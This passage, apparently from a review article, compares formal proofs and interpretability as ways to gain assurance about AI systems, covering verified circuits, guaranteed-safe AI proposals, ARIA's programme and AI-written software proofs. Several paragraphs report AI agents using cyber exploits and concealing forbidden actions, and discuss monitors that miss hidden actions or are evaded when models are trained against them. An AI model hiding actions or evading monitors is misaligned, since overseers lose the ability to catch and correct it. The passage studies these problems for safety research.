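Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts is enough to prove equivalence without a solver, as Somani acknowledges. Testing every prompt can also settle invariance and necessity. Using exact fractions avoids rounding errors in the calculation, but the deployed model still rounds. Only the robustness claim covers infinitely many cases, and the formula above answers it directly. The whole check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on the solver's search.

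A solver is more useful for finding inputs that nobody thought to test. In another of Somani's experiments, a program was supposed to describe how a circuit keeps track of quotation marks. The program matched the circuit on every example used to select it. The solver then found that the two differed on a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

Checking cases one by one also becomes impractical sooner for mechanism claims than for behaviour claims, because many interventions combine two prompts. To test whether the network uses an internal "12", a researcher would insert the value from one prompt into the run for another. The apple problem has about 950,000 prompts, which make about 900 billion such pairs, so a method that covers many pairs at once would save much computation.

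### Testing a trained network against a logical specification

Somani wrote the program first and put it into the network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, tested whether ordinary training leads a network to a program that theorists had already written. Their task was to add 1 to a binary number. Theory provides a short program for this that a two-layer transformer can carry out. For each output bit, it has three steps:

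1. Copy the input bit b in the same position.
2. Set the carry c to 1 if all the input bits to its right are 1, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Return b XOR c.

For 1011, the second bit is 0 and the two bits to its right are both 1, so the carry is 1 and the new bit is 0 XOR 1 = 1. Applying the same steps to every bit gives 1100.

Lu and colleagues trained transformers with 403,840 parameters on numbers of 8 to 24 bits, and all reached perfect accuracy on new numbers. For each of the three quantities, they then searched for a single direction in the activations that represents it. To test a direction, they ran the network on two numbers that differ in that quantity and copied the activation along that direction from one run into the other. They counted how often the output changed as the program predicts.

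Agreement was between 95% and 99% for all three quantities at all lengths, compared with 50% for guessing and for an untrained network. The best directions were also in the expected places: the copied bit after the first attention layer, the carry after the first feed-forward layer, and the result after the second. A flexible map can find any algorithm in any network, but the untrained network's score and the restriction to a single direction give some protection against this problem.

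Simple probes did much worse on this test. They could read each quantity with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activations along their directions gave the predicted output only 68% to 82% of the time. The direction that best reveals a value can differ from the one the network uses.

In one control, the researchers replaced XOR with AND or OR in the program's last step. Agreement for the result fell to between 52% and 54%, as it should, but agreement for the copied bit and the carry stayed at 98% and 96%. The paper's formula compares the network's final output with the program's in all three tests, so a wrong last step should have lowered these scores too. This conflicts with how Lu and colleagues explain the unchanged scores, which they take as a sign that each quantity was tested independently.

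The researchers call their method verification and count a quantity as verified if agreement exceeds 95%. At a 99% threshold, only the copied bit in 8-bit numbers would pass. Each score comes from 1,000 sampled pairs for every bit position, so the evidence for the formal specification is heuristic. The method could show that the specification is wrong, but it cannot prove that the network always follows it.

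### Size, inputs and changes to the model

The five studies differ in what they claim, how they support it and whether they examine the model as its developers trained it.

| Study | Model | Inputs covered | Property | Evidence | Model altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Random 2-SAT formulas | Internal steps and output match a program | Samples | No |
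| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Small vision networks | Balls around images | Circuit output stays close to the network's | Proof | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, up to 355 million parameters | Balls around the vectors of single texts | Most-attended token stays the same | Bounds, with a sampled term after the first layer | No |
| Somani | About the size of GPT-2 small (124 million) | 1,280 prompts | Circuit matches a program and needs each connection | Proof | Yes |
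| Lu and colleagues | 403,840 parameters | Binary numbers of 8 to 24 bits | Three internal quantities play their predicted roles | Samples | No |

The two studies of GPT-2-scale models make different compromises. Zhang and colleagues leave the model unchanged, but their certificates for its internal mechanisms cover only attention patterns, and the vectors around each text probably don't correspond to any other text. Somani proves what a circuit does on real prompts, but only after replacing the attention mechanism that an interpretability researcher would want to explain.

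*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based work on circuits still uses small models and certifies how a circuit behaves without identifying a unique correct circuit. A proof that "Texas" is an intermediate step would need a set of real sentences, an unaltered language model and a fixed translation from the model's activations to "Texas". None of these five studies combines all three in a proof.

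## Should assurance about AI systems rest on proofs, on interpretability, or on both?

Nobody has yet proved how an unaltered language model reasons about ordinary sentences. Some researchers still want the safety of advanced AI to depend on proofs, while others put more effort into monitoring what happens inside the models. They disagree partly because they want assurance about different things. A proof can be about a model, the software around it, or something the model has produced.

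### The case for proofs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make an especially ambitious case for proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want developers to build AI systems and hardware that provably meet human requirements. Good test results would offer little assurance, they argue, because an AI system much more capable than people might find any weakness its designers overlooked, but no system can do what is mathematically impossible. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or stop after a set time.

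Advocates of proof-based assurance expect AI to do most of the proving. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so an untrusted AI system could supply a design together with a proof, and a small trusted program could check it. The result of the check would not depend on whether the AI system was honest.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides such a guarantee into three parts:

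- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Consider a neural network that keeps the frequency of a power grid steady. Let x be the deviation from the target frequency, scaled so that it starts between −1 and 1. The world model describes how the grid responds to each command. Suppose the verifier proves that for every such x, the deviation x′ one step later satisfies

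|x′| ≤ 0.9 × |x|

After n steps, the deviation is then at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 44 steps. The verifier only has to analyse one step, and nobody needs to know how the network chooses its commands. Here |x| is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks in this way and so proves that the system settles down. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find similar functions for systems where nobody could write one by hand.

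The theorem is about the grid in the world model. If the real grid responds differently, the theorem is still true but the frequency may not settle.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this gap is too large for most of the dangers people worry about. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal errors, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software error would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

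Dickson argues that both the rules and the data are missing for biological threats. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A perfect simulation would also require data on the body's initial state. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

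Omohundro replied that physics already has complete rules for everyday conditions, and that engineers have reliable models and design rules for bridges, circuits and chemical plants. Developers also don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable.

The point about design is good, and it also explains why the undecidability theorems do not rule out provably safe systems. The point about physics is weaker. Engineers measure the strength of a steel beam rather than deriving it from particle physics, and then add a safety margin, so any guarantee for the bridge depends on those measurements. Omohundro acknowledges that an adversary could tamper with the manufacture of the beams, so the model would have to cover such attacks too.

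The DNA example also requires less than Dickson's simulation. A synthesiser could compare every order with a list of known pathogens, and a proof could show that it never makes anything that matches. This is an ordinary property of software. Proving it would be useful but would not stop someone from making a dangerous virus that is missing from the list.

Omohundro mainly aims to protect software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI, which is a narrower goal than proving that an AI system always behaves well. An AI system could still cause harm by other means, such as persuading people.

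### Specifications, weights and competition

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even models with a few billion parameters are far too large for verifiers, and that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to hardware that rounds them.

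Some designs avoid this problem because they need no proof about the weights. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In the grid example, a large neural network could propose each command. The monitor would use the world model to check whether the backup could still stabilise the grid after that command, and switch to the backup if not. Only the monitor and the backup would need proofs, so the network could be any size.

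This design still needs a world model. Hatfield-Dodds says this only moves the problem, because developers then have to convince people that the world model is accurate instead of convincing them that the network is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Advocates can answer that a formal world model is a precise record of what its designers think could go wrong, which other people can inspect and criticise. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that a proof is meaningful as evidence because its limits are stated. Writing assumptions down makes errors easier to find, but doesn't make the assumptions true. For a chatbot, it is unclear what the world model should contain, because whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

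Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. Building only AI tools that give advice would not help either, because somebody could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and automatically carrying out the answer. The design with a monitor partly answers the objection about competition, since it keeps the neural network. But a cautious monitor will sometimes block good commands, and a competitor may do without one.

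### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's ideas became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from 2024 to 2027. The original plan was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

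According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for formal verification. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do what the specialised ones were meant for. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

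ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports that the agency also cancelled a second round of funding for systems that control physical processes. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. In 2026 it invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

The change somewhat supports the objection about competition, because the original plan needed other countries and companies to accept gatekeepers. It is weaker evidence for Dickson's objection, since ARIA gives the pace of AI progress as its reason and still lists energy grids and medical devices among possible later applications. But software is easier to model than a power grid, because people have already specified how processors and programming languages should behave. Software verification also has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood prolonged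 attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

### Verifying what AI produces

Cybersecurity is a good test of the proposal to verify what AI produces instead of the AI itself. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because a checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash.

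According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test can show that a program handles the inputs tried so far, whereas the specification requires it to handle all possible inputs, up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory reserved for some data. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits.

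An attempted proof can reveal a bug. Suppose a program reads a number n from a file and then copies n bytes into a space that holds 1,024. A fuzzer finds the bug only if it generates a file that is otherwise acceptable and has n above 1,024. A proof has to show that n is at most 1,024 whenever the program starts copying. If nothing in the code ensures this, the proof fails at that point.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, the kind of error in this example. The proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its published standard. This is a stronger result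 than proving the absence of crashes, because it also covers whether the output is correct.

The no-crash guarantees cover only the 239 entry points that the fuzz tests use, inputs below the size limit, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days later, reports a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program on Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

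A more lasting limitation is that a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, such as a login function that accepts every password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can rule out the bugs.

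### Which objections do cheaper proofs answer?

The most obvious change is in the amount of labor that formal verification requires. Dickson expected AI to come too late to make formal verification much more useful, while Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Omohundro's forecast has held up much better. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents proved a theorem about a neural network and designed a chip for it in weeks of evenings and weekends. Landmark projects in formal verification used to take expert teams years. The author is a specialist, though, and does not claim that other people could do the same.

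AI may also make proofs easier to maintain. Most software changes often, and each change can break a proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points to growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs, which could make formal verification practical for such software.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with getting the specification right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing what to prove and how to model the system. If AI makes these choices too, people have to check them. Ammann likewise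 expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for auditing them.

People also have to install the fixes, and finding errors has clearly become easier than getting rid of them. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 vulnerabilities that the company had reported to open-source projects by 2 November. The company knew of patches for only 629 of them, about 12%, though some of the reports may have been too recent for the projects to act on.

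Making proofs easier to produce may help least with language models themselves. Programmers write explicit checks and loops that a prover can use, but a network's weights come from training. If Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network cancel out, then even a better prover cannot find a short proof in those cases. No one has a formal specification of honesty either. Verified software can limit what an AI agent can break into, but a verified email program will still deliver the agent's dishonest messages.

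### The case for interpretability and its critics

Interpretability researchers can study dishonest behaviour in the model that people use, without first defining it in a formal language. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to such an action, and they can't learn that from a proof that the surrounding software works correctly. Written reasoning may also become less useful for finding the cause. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

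Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field had produced little of practical value after more than a decade. They think the problem is fundamental because large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and there may be no explanation of what they do that is short enough for people to understand. They recommend starting from large-scale patterns in a network's activations instead of individual neurons and circuits.

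Much of the evidence suggests that interpretability can't completely explain a model's reasoning. Attribution graphs capture only a small part of the computation, and the neurons behind a single token are too numerous to follow. But a partial explanation can still answer a specific question, such as whether a model used Texas as an intermediate step in naming the capital of the state containing Dallas.

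Two leading teams have moved in the direction critics wanted without abandoning the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

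Even a good monitor may fall short of that. Suppose an AI agent hides a forbidden action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 90% of these tasks and 1% of all others. In a million tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 hidden actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read only about 1% of the tasks, but they would still miss ten hidden actions.

Training the model to avoid being flagged could also make the monitor worse. The model might stop hiding forbidden actions, or its activations might change so that the monitor no longer detects them. Similarly, Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning seems to have hidden shortcuts instead of preventing them.

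### Combining the two

In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary* (2026), Somani, who built the verified quotation circuit from the previous section, argues that tests show what has happened and that only formal methods can establish which failures are impossible. This is right if formal methods include exhaustive testing. If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, its failure rate on similar requests is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. At a billion requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. Interpretability can give reasons to expect fewer, but it cannot rule failures out.

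However, many safety claims are useful without ruling out a behavior entirely. A developer may want to know whether a new model deceives users less often than the old one, or why it deceived a particular user, and experiments can provide evidence about both.

The simplest way to combine proofs and interpretability is to use each method for a separate task. For an agent that handles a company's email, developers could prove that the surrounding software sends messages only to addresses on an approved list. A monitor could look for signs of deception in those messages. Developers could write the proof without understanding the model, and they could build the monitor without a formal definition of deception.

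A closer combination would use interpretability to make the model easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which AI could then prove theorems about. Solver-checked circuits are a small step in this direction, but so far they come from small or altered models. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about competition also applies, because developers will keep using the original network if the code performs worse.

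Combining the methods can also make a guarantee look stronger than it is. Suppose software blocks an agent's action whenever a "deception" feature in the model exceeds 0.5. Proving that the blocking works is easy. But people want assurance that no deceptive action gets through, which also requires the feature to exceed 0.5 whenever the agent acts deceptively. Only experiments support that last condition, so calling the whole system verified would be misleading.

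A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can keep such claims separate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one of several kinds of evidence, which also include expert judgement where data are incomplete. It also requires developers to show that the verified model corresponds to the system they built.

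Customers of AI services may not know which model they are using. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a tool that lets a customer verify which model answered a prompt. Its overhead of 70 to 95 times is too high for routine use but may be acceptable for occasional checks.

The table matches common questions to the kind of assurance that suits them best.

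| Question | Most suitable assurance | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does a written argument follow from its premises? | Proof, checked by a solver or proof assistant | Whether the translation and the premises are right |
| Can any input below a certain size crash this program? | Proof about the compiled code | Logic bugs, and differences between the modelled and the real computer |
| Will a neural controller keep a power grid stable? | Proof about a monitor and backup, with measurements of the grid | Whether the world model is accurate |
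| Which model produced this answer? | Proof of the computation | Whether the answer is right |
| How often does a language model fail on typical requests? | Random testing | Rare failures and deliberate attacks |
| Can a language model ever give a certain answer? | Proof, feasible so far only in restricted cases | Prompts and settings outside the specification |
| Why did a model take a particular action? | Interpretability, tested by interventions | Other explanations that fit the same evidence |
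| Is an agent hiding a forbidden action? | Monitoring of activations, with human review | Missed cases and changes in the model after training |
| Can an agent get into systems it has no permission to use? | Proof about the software that restricts it | Harm done with the access it does have |
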